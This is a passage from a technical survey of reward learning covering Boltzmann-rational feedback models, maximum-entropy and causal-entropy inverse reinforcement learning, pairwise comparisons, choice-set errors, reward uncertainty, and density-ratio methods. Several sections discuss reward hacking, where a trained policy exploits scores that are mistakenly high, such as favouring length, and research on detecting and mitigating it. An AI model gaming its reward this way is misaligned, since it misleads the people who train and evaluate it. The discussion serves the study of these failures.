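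$$\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} P(c)\, R(\psi(c)) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} R(\psi(c)) - \varepsilon$$

The derivation, like that of MaxEnt IRL, takes the highest-entropy distribution that meets the satisficing condition. This condition constrains the reward itself instead of a list of features, so the result is $P(c) \propto e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}$, where $\beta$ is now the Lagrange multiplier on the condition.

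Each $\varepsilon$ belongs to exactly one $\beta$ unless all options are equally good. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to $\beta$ is the variance of the reward under the softmax, which is positive when the options differ in reward. Expected reward therefore rises with $\beta$, and $\varepsilon$ falls. For four routes with returns of 2, 1, 0 and 0, an average shortfall of 0.18 corresponds to $\beta = 2$, a shortfall of 0.55 to $\beta = 1$, and a shortfall of 1.25 to random choice, where $\beta = 0$. Larger shortfalls correspond to negative $\beta$, which goes to minus infinity for someone who always picks a worst option.

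Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann-rationality "are in fact equivalent", which is a stronger claim than their derivation supports. Simon's satisficer rejects any option below the threshold. In the derivation, the threshold applies only to the average reward, so the chooser still takes the worst routes some of the time.

The derivation also gives no reason to expect the same $\beta$ in different choice sets. Suppose the driver who falls 0.55 short with four routes chooses between only the best two, with returns of 2 and 1. Choosing at random falls short by only 0.5 on average, so a shortfall of 0.55 would require a negative $\beta$ of about −0.2. If someone's tolerance for error is constant, their rationality coefficient therefore varies with the choice set. The framework allows a separate $\beta$ for each type of feedback.

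### From choices to a belief about the reward

Each choice is evidence about the reward, so the analyst can start from a prior belief $P(R)$ and update it by Bayes's rule:

$$P(R \mid c) \propto P(c \mid R, \mathcal{C})\, P(R)$$

If the two rug costs were equally likely beforehand, seeing the person press the off button raises the probability that the rug costs 4 from 0.5 to 0.881/(0.881 + 0.269) = 0.77. A perfectly rational person would never have pressed the button if the rug cost 1, so this probability approaches 1 as $\beta$ goes to infinity.

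Now suppose the same person prefers a detour to crossing the rug. The detour also reaches the door but loses 1 for the extra time, so its return is 1 whatever the penalty for crossing the rug. The probability of preferring the detour is $\sigma(1 - 1) = 0.5$ if the penalty is 1 and $\sigma(1 + 2) = 0.953$ if it is 4. Multiplying these by the probabilities of the off press gives 0.134 and 0.839, so the probability that the penalty is 4 rises to 0.86.

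This multiplication works for any mixture of feedback, provided that the observations are independent once the reward is fixed. For choices $c_1, \dots, c_n$, each with its own choice set, grounding and rationality coefficient,

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid R) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\beta_i R(\psi_i(c_i))}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} e^{\beta_i R(\psi_i(c))}}$$

Because every factor refers to the same reward, the analyst can avoid deciding how many comparisons a demonstration is worth, but only if the $\beta_i$ are known, since doubling one $\beta_i$ makes that type of feedback count for more.

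Jeon and colleagues illustrate combining feedback types with a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They began with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. A hand-written reward that worked in two training environments eliminated many of them, but the remaining weights still produced different behavior in two new environments. Adding one improved trajectory and one comparison left only weights that produced the right path in all four environments. This was a constructed example with error-free feedback.

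### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

In this framework, a learner can also use its posterior to choose the next type of feedback to ask for, by picking the one with the highest expected *information gain*, meaning the one whose answer would change the posterior most on average.

Jeon and colleagues tested active selection in eight gridworlds of 25 by 25 squares, using four for the queries and four for testing. The reward was linear in each square's red, green and blue values. A simulated person answered ten queries, and the results are averages over 50 true rewards. One algorithm could request only demonstrations, another only comparisons, and a third could choose between them at every step.

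Demonstrations narrowed the possible reward functions quickly and then stalled, while comparisons were slower but narrowed them further. The algorithm with access to both selected demonstrations early and comparisons later. It ended with lower regret than demonstrations alone, and reached that level in fewer queries than comparisons alone. *Regret* here is the return lost on the test maps by optimizing the learned reward instead of the true one. Two earlier teams had chosen the same order by hand, one for Atari games and the other for robot motion.

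The simulated person in the experiment never made a mistake, so each answer eliminated every reward inconsistent with it, and the Boltzmann likelihood wasn't used. The algorithm picked the query that would leave the smallest set of rewards, rather than the one with the highest information gain.

Under these rules, demonstrations unsurprisingly come first, since each one contains a whole set of comparisons. They eventually stop narrowing down the reward because many rewards have the same best path. A comparison between two inferior paths can still separate those rewards. The scoring also favored demonstrations somewhat, since the algorithm rated them by the average number of rewards left over and comparisons by the worst case. How far the result extends to people who make mistakes, or to settings where demonstrations and comparisons take different amounts of effort, is untested here.

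### Learning from the type of feedback

Multiplying the likelihoods is reasonable if an engineer asks for demonstrations one day and comparisons the next. It is less reasonable if the person can choose among several types of feedback, because the choice of type is also informative. For example, someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged it has also judged that a nudge would not be enough.

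Jeon and colleagues call this decision *meta-choice* and model it with another softmax. Let $\bar{R}_i$ be the expected return of the trajectories that would result if the person used feedback type $i$, allowing for their mistakes within that type. They choose type $i$ with probability

$$P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta_0 \bar{R}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_0 \bar{R}_j}}$$

and then pick an option from $\mathcal{C}_i$ by the usual rule. The coefficient $\beta_0$ measures how well they choose between types, which is a different skill from using any one of them. A person may know that a heavy robot needs a push and still push it badly.

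In the experiment, a simulated person could correct or switch off a robot that was heading for a goal near lava. In one layout, every correction led through the lava, so the off button was the better choice, and an analyst who took this into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, a correction was better, and the person's decision not to press the off button showed how much the goal mattered. Modeling the meta-choice, meaning the person's choice of feedback type, lowered regret on held-out maps, and did so by more as $\beta_0$ rose. This is a best case because the simulated person followed the same equation the analyst assumed. When the person instead picked the feedback type at random, assuming a meta-choice gave worse results than ignoring it.

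Chatbot users face a similar decision about whether to give feedback, and most don't give any. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) trains reward models on signals such as whether a user copied a response. It treats a copy as the result of both liking the response and bothering to act on it. If a user didn't copy a response, it may have been bad, or the user may have liked it and not bothered to copy it.

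### Testing the unification

The framework doesn't absorb every earlier method unchanged. The clearest exception is learning from the initial state of an environment. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, pointed out that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is still intact, the people who live there probably care about it. To score a candidate reward, they add up the probabilities of all the past trajectories that end in the observed state $s$:

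$$P(s \mid R) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s} P(\tau \mid R)$$

Jeon and colleagues instead treat the state as the option the person chose, and ground it to a uniform distribution over the trajectories that end there. The average return of those trajectories then goes into the exponent:

$$P(s \mid R) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \cdot \underset{\tau \text{ ending in } s}{\text{average}}\, R(\tau)\Big)$$

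These formulas can give very different probabilities. Suppose someone could have left a hallway tidy in two ways, with returns of 2 and −2, or untidy in one way, with a return of 0. With $\beta = 1$, the original method gives the tidy hallway a probability of $(e^2 + e^{-2})/(e^2 + e^{-2} + 1) = 0.88$, since the person would almost certainly have taken the good route to it. The altered version averages the returns for each state, as if the person had picked their route to it at random. Both averages are 0, so the probability is 0.5. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions would match only if probability were linear in reward rather than exponential.

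Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) built on the original work in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*. They trained networks to simulate human actions backwards in time, and reproduced a skill in the physics simulator MuJoCo from a single state.

Pressing the off button can also be interpreted in more than one way. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz et al., 2026), which presents a method for learning from several types of feedback at once, models a supervisor who becomes more likely to stop the robot as its mistakes accumulate. A mistake is an action with a lower Q-value than the best one available. In the framework's version, the reward from past actions cancels out, so a press is evidence only about the robot's planned actions. Which model is better presumably depends on whether the supervisor has lost patience or has spotted a danger ahead.

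Papers differ even in how they model demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) adopts the framework by name but models a demonstration as a series of softmax choices over Q-values, as Baur and colleagues also do. Jeon and colleagues allow for this variant in a footnote. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, formalize six types of feedback in the framework's terms, but in training they turn each demonstration into a comparison with random behavior, which worked better in their experiments than a comparison with other suboptimal behavior. They fit ratings by squared error rather than with a softmax choice model.

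The framework is better understood as a method for modeling feedback than as a theory of how people give it. With enough freedom over the choice set and the grounding, an analyst can fit almost any behavior into the framework, and two analysts can fit the same behavior in incompatible ways. Its predictions come from the choice set and grounding the analyst picks, either of which can be wrong.

### When the assumed choice set is wrong

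Suppose a driver who dislikes hills picks a route with one hill because it is the best route she knows, and she has never heard of a flat alternative. If the analyst assumes she was choosing between these two routes, the fit wrongly raises the weight on hills, because she appears to have preferred the hilly route to the flat one.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, measured how much such errors matter. They used four 20-by-20 gridworlds with lava and a goal, and a reward that also depended on how long the robot took. For each kind of error, they drew six random pairs of choice sets per gridworld, one real and one assumed, for a total of 24 runs. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in the real set. The robot then inferred a posterior with each set and planned with the average reward weights under each posterior. Regret is the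 true return lost by using the assumed set instead of the real one, so it is negative when the error helps.

| Best option lies in | Assumed set, relative to the real one | Mean regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sets | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Both sets | Larger | −0.04 |
| Both sets | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| Assumed set only | Larger | 0.228 |
| Assumed set only | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

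The median regret was 0 in every row, so the wrong choice set usually made no difference to the final behavior. The regret is concentrated in the last row, the only case where the person's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set. Even there, a single run with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the mean. The experiment shows that a severe failure can happen and how, but 24 runs are too few to estimate how often it does.

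The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed sets reverses the sign of the regret if the person would give the same demonstration from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero when both orders are equally likely.

Real mistakes about choice sets are unlikely to be random. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people tend to do when someone mentions a goal. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. When the person had to demonstrate a long path through lava, the robot treated the safe path as one they had rejected, and the regret was 0.666. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set because this makes the worst case less likely, although in this example the assumed set was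 larger than the person's actual one.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists the need for complete information about the menu of choices as a limitation of learning from demonstrations. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the analyst knows which two responses the annotator was shown. They don't avoid it completely, because an annotator who skims the second of two long answers hasn't really compared them.

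### Point estimates and posteriors

Developers of reward models usually keep the likelihood but drop the prior and the posterior. Exact Bayesian inference over the weights of a large network is intractable, so they use the single best-fitting reward. Suppose annotators prefer one response to the other in 3 of 4 comparisons for one pair, and in 75 of 100 for a second pair. The maximum-likelihood score difference is 1.1 for both pairs, but the standard error is about 1.15 for the first and 0.23 for the second. A reward model that outputs only scores would not show that the first difference is much less certain.

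Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, observe that such models "provide no uncertainty", which leaves policy training free to exploit scores that are high by mistake. They derive a correction for models that do supply a distribution. If the reward for a response is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the policy should train on

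$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original language model. They set the strength of the caution equal to this weight for simplicity, although the two could differ. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and two responses that both score 2 on average, a standard deviation of 0.2 reduces the reward to 1.96 and a standard deviation of 1 reduces it to 1.

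Several recent methods bring back a prior and an approximate posterior. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, keep the Bradley-Terry likelihood for language models but build the score from non-negative factors, with a prior that favors using only a few of them. They approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution, a technique called *variational inference*, and report less over-optimization of the learned reward. The distribution covers the factors and the final layer's weights, but the large network underneath is still a point estimate. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a posterior from a few examples in the model's input, so users can adjust the reward without retraining.

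Baur and colleagues come closest to the original proposal. They multiply the likelihoods of comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, then approximate the posterior over one shared reward. On small gridworlds, their method took about a thirtieth of the computing time of the standard sampling method, with comparable or better results. Using all four types of feedback gave the best or nearly the best performance in four of six environments, but on a lunar-landing task, demonstrations alone did better than all four together. All the feedback was simulated, and none of the tasks involved a language model.

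Other researchers add uncertainty without a posterior. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's errors on held-out data into error bars for new predictions. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for uncertainty-aware reward modeling and finds no consistent winner. Error bars are useful only if they are accurate, and Hahami and colleagues suspect that the usual training labels make accuracy harder to achieve. The labels record only which response won, whether annotators prefer it 51% or 99% of the time.

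## The denominator: planning, chance and sampled alternatives

If a driver can choose among four routes, the partition function has four terms. If she has to travel 20 blocks east and 20 blocks north on a street grid, never driving west or south, she has about 138 billion routes, and MaxEnt IRL needs a term for each. Computing only the gradient doesn't help, because it includes the expected features, which are an average over the same routes. A pairwise comparison has two terms in its denominator however large the city is. This accounts for most of the practical difference between the two methods.

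### Summing over every trajectory

The sum is manageable when routes overlap. Every route that reaches a given junction has the same possible continuations, so the analyst can add up the continuations once per junction and reuse the result. Set $V = 0$ at the destination and work backwards:

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a e^{\beta (r(s,a) + V(s'))}$$

Here $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. At the start state, the partition function is $e^{\beta V(s_0)}$. This procedure is called *soft value iteration* because it replaces the maximum in ordinary value iteration with the log of a sum of exponentials. The grid has 441 junctions, so 440 small sums replace the 138 billion terms. For the four routes, the procedure gives $V(s_0) = 2.49$, the log of the full sum of 12.11.

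When a task has no fixed end to work back from, the analyst multiplies $V(s')$ by the discount factor and repeats the update until the values stop changing. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the update is a contraction, meaning each pass brings any two sets of values closer together, so the values converge from any starting point.

A second pass, this time forwards, gives the gradient. From $V$ the analyst has the probability of each turn, $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{\beta(r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s))}$. Starting with one visit to the start state, each junction's visits divide among the next junctions according to these probabilities:

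$$D(s') = \sum_{(s,a) \text{ leading to } s'} D(s)\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

$D(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$ is then the expected number of times per trip that the driver takes action $a$ in state $s$, which *Reward Advancement* (2019) calls the expected visitation frequency. Multiplying it by the features of each street and summing the results gives the expected features in the gradient.

Both passes depend on the reward, so the analyst has to repeat them after every gradient step, solving a planning problem each time. Gleave and Toyer call this scheme *dual ascent*.

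This shortcut doesn't work for text. Different routes can lead to the same junction, but only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial response. The possible responses therefore form a tree whose branches never rejoin, and the backward pass would have to visit every partial response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Deterministic dynamics make the trajectory softmax valid for language models, but its denominator still has too many terms to compute.

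### Sampling the denominator

When the sum is too large, the analyst can estimate it from a sample. For any distribution $q$ that gives every trajectory some chance,

$$\sum_\tau e^{\beta R(\tau)} = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\, \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}$$

so the average of $e^{\beta R(\tau)}/q(\tau)$ over trajectories drawn from $q$ is an unbiased estimate of the partition function. This technique is *importance sampling*. Its accuracy depends on $q$. For the four routes, the true sum is 12.11. If the analyst draws routes uniformly, a single draw gives an estimate of 29.6 for A, 10.9 for B, and 4 for C or D. If the analyst draws them with the softmax probabilities, every draw gives exactly 12.11.

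The best sampler is therefore the policy that the analyst was trying to avoid computing. Finn and colleagues (2016) addressed this circularity with *guided cost learning*, which alternates between training a sampling policy on the current reward and using that policy's trajectories to update the reward. The sampler need not be optimal, because importance weights correct for the difference between it and the best sampler, though the estimates are noisy when that difference is large. The analyst also no longer needs the transition probabilities, only an environment or simulator in which the sampler can act. Gleave and Toyer list guided cost learning among the methods that extended MaxEnt IRL from small problems to continuous control of simulated robots.

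A bad sample can leave the loss with no lower bound, which is worse than adding noise. If the driver demonstrates route A and the analyst draws two routes uniformly, there is a 56% chance that neither draw is A. The estimated denominator then omits A while the numerator includes it, so raising A's score always lowers the loss. Adding the demonstration to the sampled set fixes this particular failure. With one sampled route besides the demonstration, the denominator has two terms, as in a Bradley-Terry comparison.

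### What a displayed pair removes

In a real comparison, the two terms are the whole choice set and not a sample from a larger one. Write $q(y_1, y_2)$ for the probability that the developer shows this pair to an annotator. The probability of the record is

$$q(y_1, y_2) \cdot \sigma\big(\beta(r(y_c) - r(y_r))\big)$$

The first factor doesn't contain the reward, so it drops out of the gradient. The two responses can therefore come from the same model, different models or a person, and fitting the reward requires neither a planner nor a model of the environment. The same applies when the items are clips of behavior in an environment with many steps. In their analysis of such environments, Zhu and colleagues describe each comparison by the difference between the two trajectories' summed features, without any transition probabilities.

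Transition probabilities also appear as separate factors in the likelihood of a demonstration, and those factors drop out too. However, the demonstrator's policy depends on what she expects to happen next, so the probabilities still affect the likelihood through her planning. An annotator choosing between two finished trajectories doesn't have to predict anything, at least in the model.

The developer still solves a planning problem, but only once, when training the language model on the finished score. Another drawback, which Gleave and Toyer mention, is that actively asking for comparisons requires more mental effort from the user than collecting demonstrations, which a car manufacturer, for example, can get from its customers' ordinary driving.

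More seriously, nothing lowers the score of an option that nobody displayed. Suppose a fifth route, E, runs through a tunnel that no driver uses, and the current fit gives it a return of 3. MaxEnt IRL would predict E for $e^3/(12.11 + e^3)$, or 62%, of trips. The logs contain no such trips, so the gradient sharply lowers E's score. A comparison dataset without E leaves its score at 3, or at whatever value the reward model generalizes from the other routes, and a planner that maximizes the score will then choose E. Zhu and colleagues prove that a policy which picks the top-scoring action under the maximum-likelihood reward can fail even when a more cautious policy would succeed. Their remedy is pessimism, which discounts actions poorly represented in the data.

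Another remedy is to keep collecting comparisons of the policy's own outputs as it trains, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. If the policy starts to exploit a score that is too high, annotators see the resulting behavior and vote against it. The policy has much the same role as the sampler in guided cost learning, since it finds trajectories that the current reward scores too highly.

### Luck in the denominator

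So far, each action has had one possible result. Now suppose someone can take a safe payment of 5 or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 1 on average. With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational chooser who compares averages takes the gamble with probability $\sigma(1 - 5) \approx 0.02$.

An obvious way to extend the trajectory softmax to this case is to multiply each trajectory's exponentiated return by the probability of its chance events. The safe payment has a weight of $e^5 \approx 148$, winning the gamble $0.1 \times e^{10} \approx 2{,}203$, and losing it $0.9 \times e^0 = 0.9$. Dividing the sum of the gamble's two weights by the total gives the gamble a probability of 0.94.

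This happens because the model treats winning as the person's choice. It assigns 0.937 to gambling and winning but only 0.0004 to gambling and losing, so a gambler would win more than 99.9% of the time, when the real chance is 1 in 10. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) states the problem more generally. Any distribution over trajectories that a person can produce must factor into their policy and the transition probabilities, but the maximum-entropy solution over whole paths might not factor this way.

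Ziebart (2010) corrected this with *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the person's actions, given what they know when they act:

$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

To find the policy that best trades off return against causal entropy, start with the last decision. Nothing happens after it except the payoff, so the best trade-off there is a softmax over expected payoffs. The value of that trade-off then becomes part of the payoff for the previous decision, and so on backwards. With $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of reaching $s'$, the result is

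$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

and $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{\beta(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$. This is the *maximum causal entropy policy*. The non-causal model has the same recursion except in its treatment of chance, where it uses

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\beta V(s')}$$

Averaging exponentials before taking the log gives extra weight to the best outcomes. The causal version averages the values themselves.

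A second distortion is easy to confuse with this one. Gleave and Toyer split the ordinary entropy of a trajectory into the causal entropy of the actions and the entropy of the environment's transitions. Maximizing the total therefore favors actions with uncertain results, even among distributions that some policy could produce. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the second part a "bonus entropy" and explains that without the correction, a policy may favor parts of the environment just because they are random. The outcome of the gamble has an entropy of 0.33, so the bonus raises the gamble's value from 1 to 1.33.

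| Treatment of chance | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log of the average exponentiated payoff (non-causal) | 7.70 | 0.937 |
| Average payoff plus entropy of the outcome | 1.33 | 0.025 |
| Average payoff (causal) | 1 | 0.018 |

In this example, the entropy bonus adds only a small error, and nearly all of the error comes from treating lucky outcomes as if the chooser had controlled them. Someone who gambled with the non-causal probability would earn 1.25 on average, compared with 4.93 under the causal policy.

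The error also affects the inferred reward. Suppose a person follows the causal policy and gambles 1.8% of the time. If an analyst knows the safe payment is worth 5 but has to infer the value of the prize, the non-causal model matches this rate only if the prize is worth 2.9, when it is actually worth 10. The model overstates a gambler's chance of winning, so it has to understate the prize's value to match how rarely the person gambles.

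If each action has only one possible result, the average and the log-average are equal. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) confirms that the causal model is then identical to the original MaxEnt model of 2008. This applies to a chatbot that writes a response without outside input, but not to one that searches the web or runs code partway through, because it doesn't choose what comes back.

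### Comparing a lucky result with a safe one

Suppose an annotator compares two finished trajectories, a lucky gamble that paid 10 and a safe payment of 5. The Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of $\sigma(10 - 5) = 0.993$ that the annotator prefers the gamble. The annotator is right that 10 is better than 5, but this preference is not evidence that gambling was a good decision.

This does no harm if the reward model scores outcomes. It correctly learns that the prize is worth 5 more than the safe payment, and a planner that knows the odds will still take the safe payment. But the odds have to be taken into account at some stage, and with comparisons this happens only during policy training.

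A reward model that sees only the decision has to average over the luck in the data, and the logistic function distorts that average. For example, suppose a different gamble pays 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 20 otherwise. It is worth −2 on average, 7 less than the safe payment of 5. In comparisons of realized outcomes, it beats the safe payment whenever it pays off, so it gets about 60% of the votes. A reward model trained on those votes would score the gamble 0.39 higher than the safe option. The votes reflect that a loss is worse than 5 but barely reflect how much worse, so a few large losses can't outweigh many small wins.

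An annotator could allow for luck and vote against a reckless decision that happened to work. The likelihood would then have to use a quantity other than the return, but which quantity to use is a question about what people evaluate, not about the denominator.

### Setting a demonstration against a sample

Some methods use the Bradley-Terry pairwise loss but label each pair by where the responses came from, without asking anyone which one they prefer. They take one response from an expert, sample another from a baseline model, and train a scoring function to rank the expert's response higher.

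Bayes's rule shows what such a score learns. Let $\pi_E(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the expert gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ the probability that the baseline does. Draw one response from each and shuffle them. The two possible assignments were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that $y_1$ came from the expert is

$$\frac{\pi_E(y_1 \mid x)\, \pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_E(y_1 \mid x)\, \pi_0(y_2 \mid x) + \pi_0(y_1 \mid x)\, \pi_E(y_2 \mid x)}$$

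Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator turns this into

$$\sigma\big(h(x, y_1) - h(x, y_2)\big), \qquad h(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The logistic loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the learned score is therefore $h(x, y)$ plus an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The function $h$ is the log *density ratio* of expert to baseline, which exists whether or not the expert was trying to maximize anything.

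Turning the ratio into a reward takes an assumption about the expert. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational over all responses, then $\log \pi_E$ is $\beta R$ plus a constant, and

$$h(x, y) = \beta R(x, y) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

The extra term vanishes only if the baseline is uniform. We can compare two baselines when the expert is the driver whose four routes have returns of 2, 1, 0 and 0.

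| Route | Return | Expert | Score against a uniform baseline | Second baseline | Score against the second baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0.610 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| B | 1 | 0.225 | −0.11 | 0.3 | −0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0.083 | −1.11 | 0.1 | −0.19 |
| D | 0 | 0.083 | −1.11 | 0.1 | −0.19 |

The differences between scores match the differences in return when the baseline is uniform. With the second baseline, B scores lower than C and D, although the driver prefers B to both. B is even more common under that baseline than among her own trips, so seeing B is evidence that the trip wasn't hers. A planner using this score would therefore favor C and D over B.

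Adding $\log \pi_0(y \mid x)$ back to the score fixes this. It is the same correction as dividing by $q$ in importance sampling. Adversarial IRL, a later method that Gleave and Toyer cover alongside guided cost learning, builds it into the classifier that separates expert from sampled behavior. A real comparison needs no correction, because the annotator's preference between A and B doesn't depend on how often the developer shows them.

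The other assumption that works is that the expert started from the baseline and moved towards higher reward. If $\pi_E$ is the best policy for a reward $R$ with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ for departing from $\pi_0$, then $\pi_E(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}$. The baseline cancels in the log ratio $\log\big(\pi_E(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$, which equals $R(x,y)/\lambda$ plus a constant for each prompt.

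### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

RLHF is designed to produce this kind of expert. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model from before and after RLHF to try to reconstruct the reward that changed it. The aim is to find *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score through features such as length without giving better answers.

For each prompt, the researchers sampled one response from the trained model and four from the original model, then fitted a score to identify the trained model's response among the five. The loss is a softmax over the five scores, which extends the two-response derivation to a larger set. The researchers knew which model had written each response, so the labels were always correct and nobody had to compare the responses. Human preferences were involved only earlier, through the reward models used in the RLHF stage.

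Beigi and colleagues tested the method on five reward models, with Llama-2-7B as the original language model. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and original rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They say in the introduction that it was at least 0.89 in every configuration, but their detailed results contradict this. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairwise preferences. Their derivation drops the penalty weight between two steps, so the score they recover is $R/\lambda$, which changes the scale but not the rankings.

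They also trained the original model again using the reconstructed reward. GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the first RLHF model and preferred them 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. In a separate comparison of methods, fine-tuning on the RLHF model's outputs reached only 38.5%, the reconstructed reward reached 48.1%, and Direct Preference Optimization, with the RLHF model's outputs as the preferred responses, reached 49.6%. The advantage of the reconstructed reward over Direct Preference Optimization is therefore that it gives researchers a separate score they can inspect.

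With one alternative sampled for the denominator, which gives the ordinary logistic loss, the correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.89 for four. Using sixteen raised it only to 0.90, and training took almost four times as long as with four.

These results are good evidence that the density ratio recovers a reward when the expert is a penalized optimizer that started from the baseline. They don't carry over to human experts, because a person who writes an example answer didn't start from the language model's distribution. The score may then only measure how recognizably human the writing is.

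### Rankings by noise and by outcome

Researchers first used the pairwise loss in IRL to learn from demonstrations of unequal quality. In 2019, Brown and colleagues introduced two methods for learning from demonstrators who are not very good at the task. The first, T-REX, fits a reward to ranked demonstrations with the Bradley-Terry loss, so that higher-ranked trajectories get higher returns. A planner that maximizes this reward may outperform every demonstrator, because the reward can extrapolate the trend from bad to mediocre to good. The loss is the same whether the ranking comes from a person or a recorded score.

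The second, D-REX, does not need the ranking. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to that policy's actions, and assumes that noisier trajectories are worse. No one compares the trajectories, so the labels reflect the assumption that the demonstrators were at least better than chance.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that the theory behind these methods guarantees improvement over the demonstrators, but not recovery of the rewards that make the best policy optimal. The methods also need strict preferences, so they can't use two demonstrators who are equally good at different things. Kim and colleagues construct datasets for which both a ranking estimator and a MaxEnt estimator produce a reward under which the truly optimal policy scores lower than another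 by a fixed amount, even as some mixture of the demonstrators comes arbitrarily close to optimal. Their own method avoids this problem in these cases, but it needs an upper bound on how far each demonstrator is from optimal.

The labels can also come from outcomes. Islam's doctoral dissertation, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), applied the pairwise loss to hospital records of patients at risk of septic shock, a life-threatening drop in blood pressure caused by infection. The method pairs every patient who avoided shock with every patient who didn't, and fits a reward that gives the first group higher returns. One of the three datasets, from the Mayo Clinic, has 2,555 patients in each group, enough for about 6.5 million pairs.

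Two leading clinicians applied a definition of septic shock based on blood pressure readings and the use of certain drugs, and the label for every pair follows from that definition. No clinician compared two courses of treatment and chose the better one. The rejected trajectories come from real patients, treated in the same hospitals and by the same kind of clinicians as the others, not from a baseline policy.

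This changes what the density ratio means. When two policies act in the same environment, the transition probabilities are the same for both and cancel, leaving only the difference in how they act. When an outcome divides the trajectories into groups, they don't cancel. By Bayes's rule,

$$\log \frac{P(\tau \mid \text{no shock})}{P(\tau \mid \text{shock})} = \log \frac{P(\text{no shock} \mid \tau)}{P(\text{shock} \mid \tau)} + \text{constant}$$

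so a flexible score trained on all the pairs would learn the log-odds that a patient with this record avoids shock. That is a prognosis. A patient who arrived only mildly ill would score well almost regardless of treatment, just as the lucky gamble beat the safe payment.

Islam's reward departs from this ideal in several ways. It is linear in a set of patient states and treatment patterns, and the method gives more weight to decisions that seem to have contributed to the outcome. The method also groups patients by their risk before treatment and calculates some of the weights within each group. This should reduce the confusion between good care and good luck, but the loss still pairs patients from different groups, so a low-risk patient who stayed well counts as evidence against the treatment of a high-risk patient who went into shock.

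Islam measured the contribution of the failed trajectories by fitting an ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL reward to the successful patients alone. On the Mayo data, the Jaccard score, which measures the overlap between predicted and recorded treatment decisions, fell from 0.794 to 0.540. But the area under the ROC curve, another measure of how well the policy predicts those decisions, fell only from 0.670 to 0.655. Removing either of the method's two weighting schemes also lowered the Jaccard score by nearly as much as removing the failures. These scores all measure agreement with what clinicians did, so they can't establish that a patient treated according to the learned reward would have been more likely to avoid shock.

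## What the data can determine about the reward

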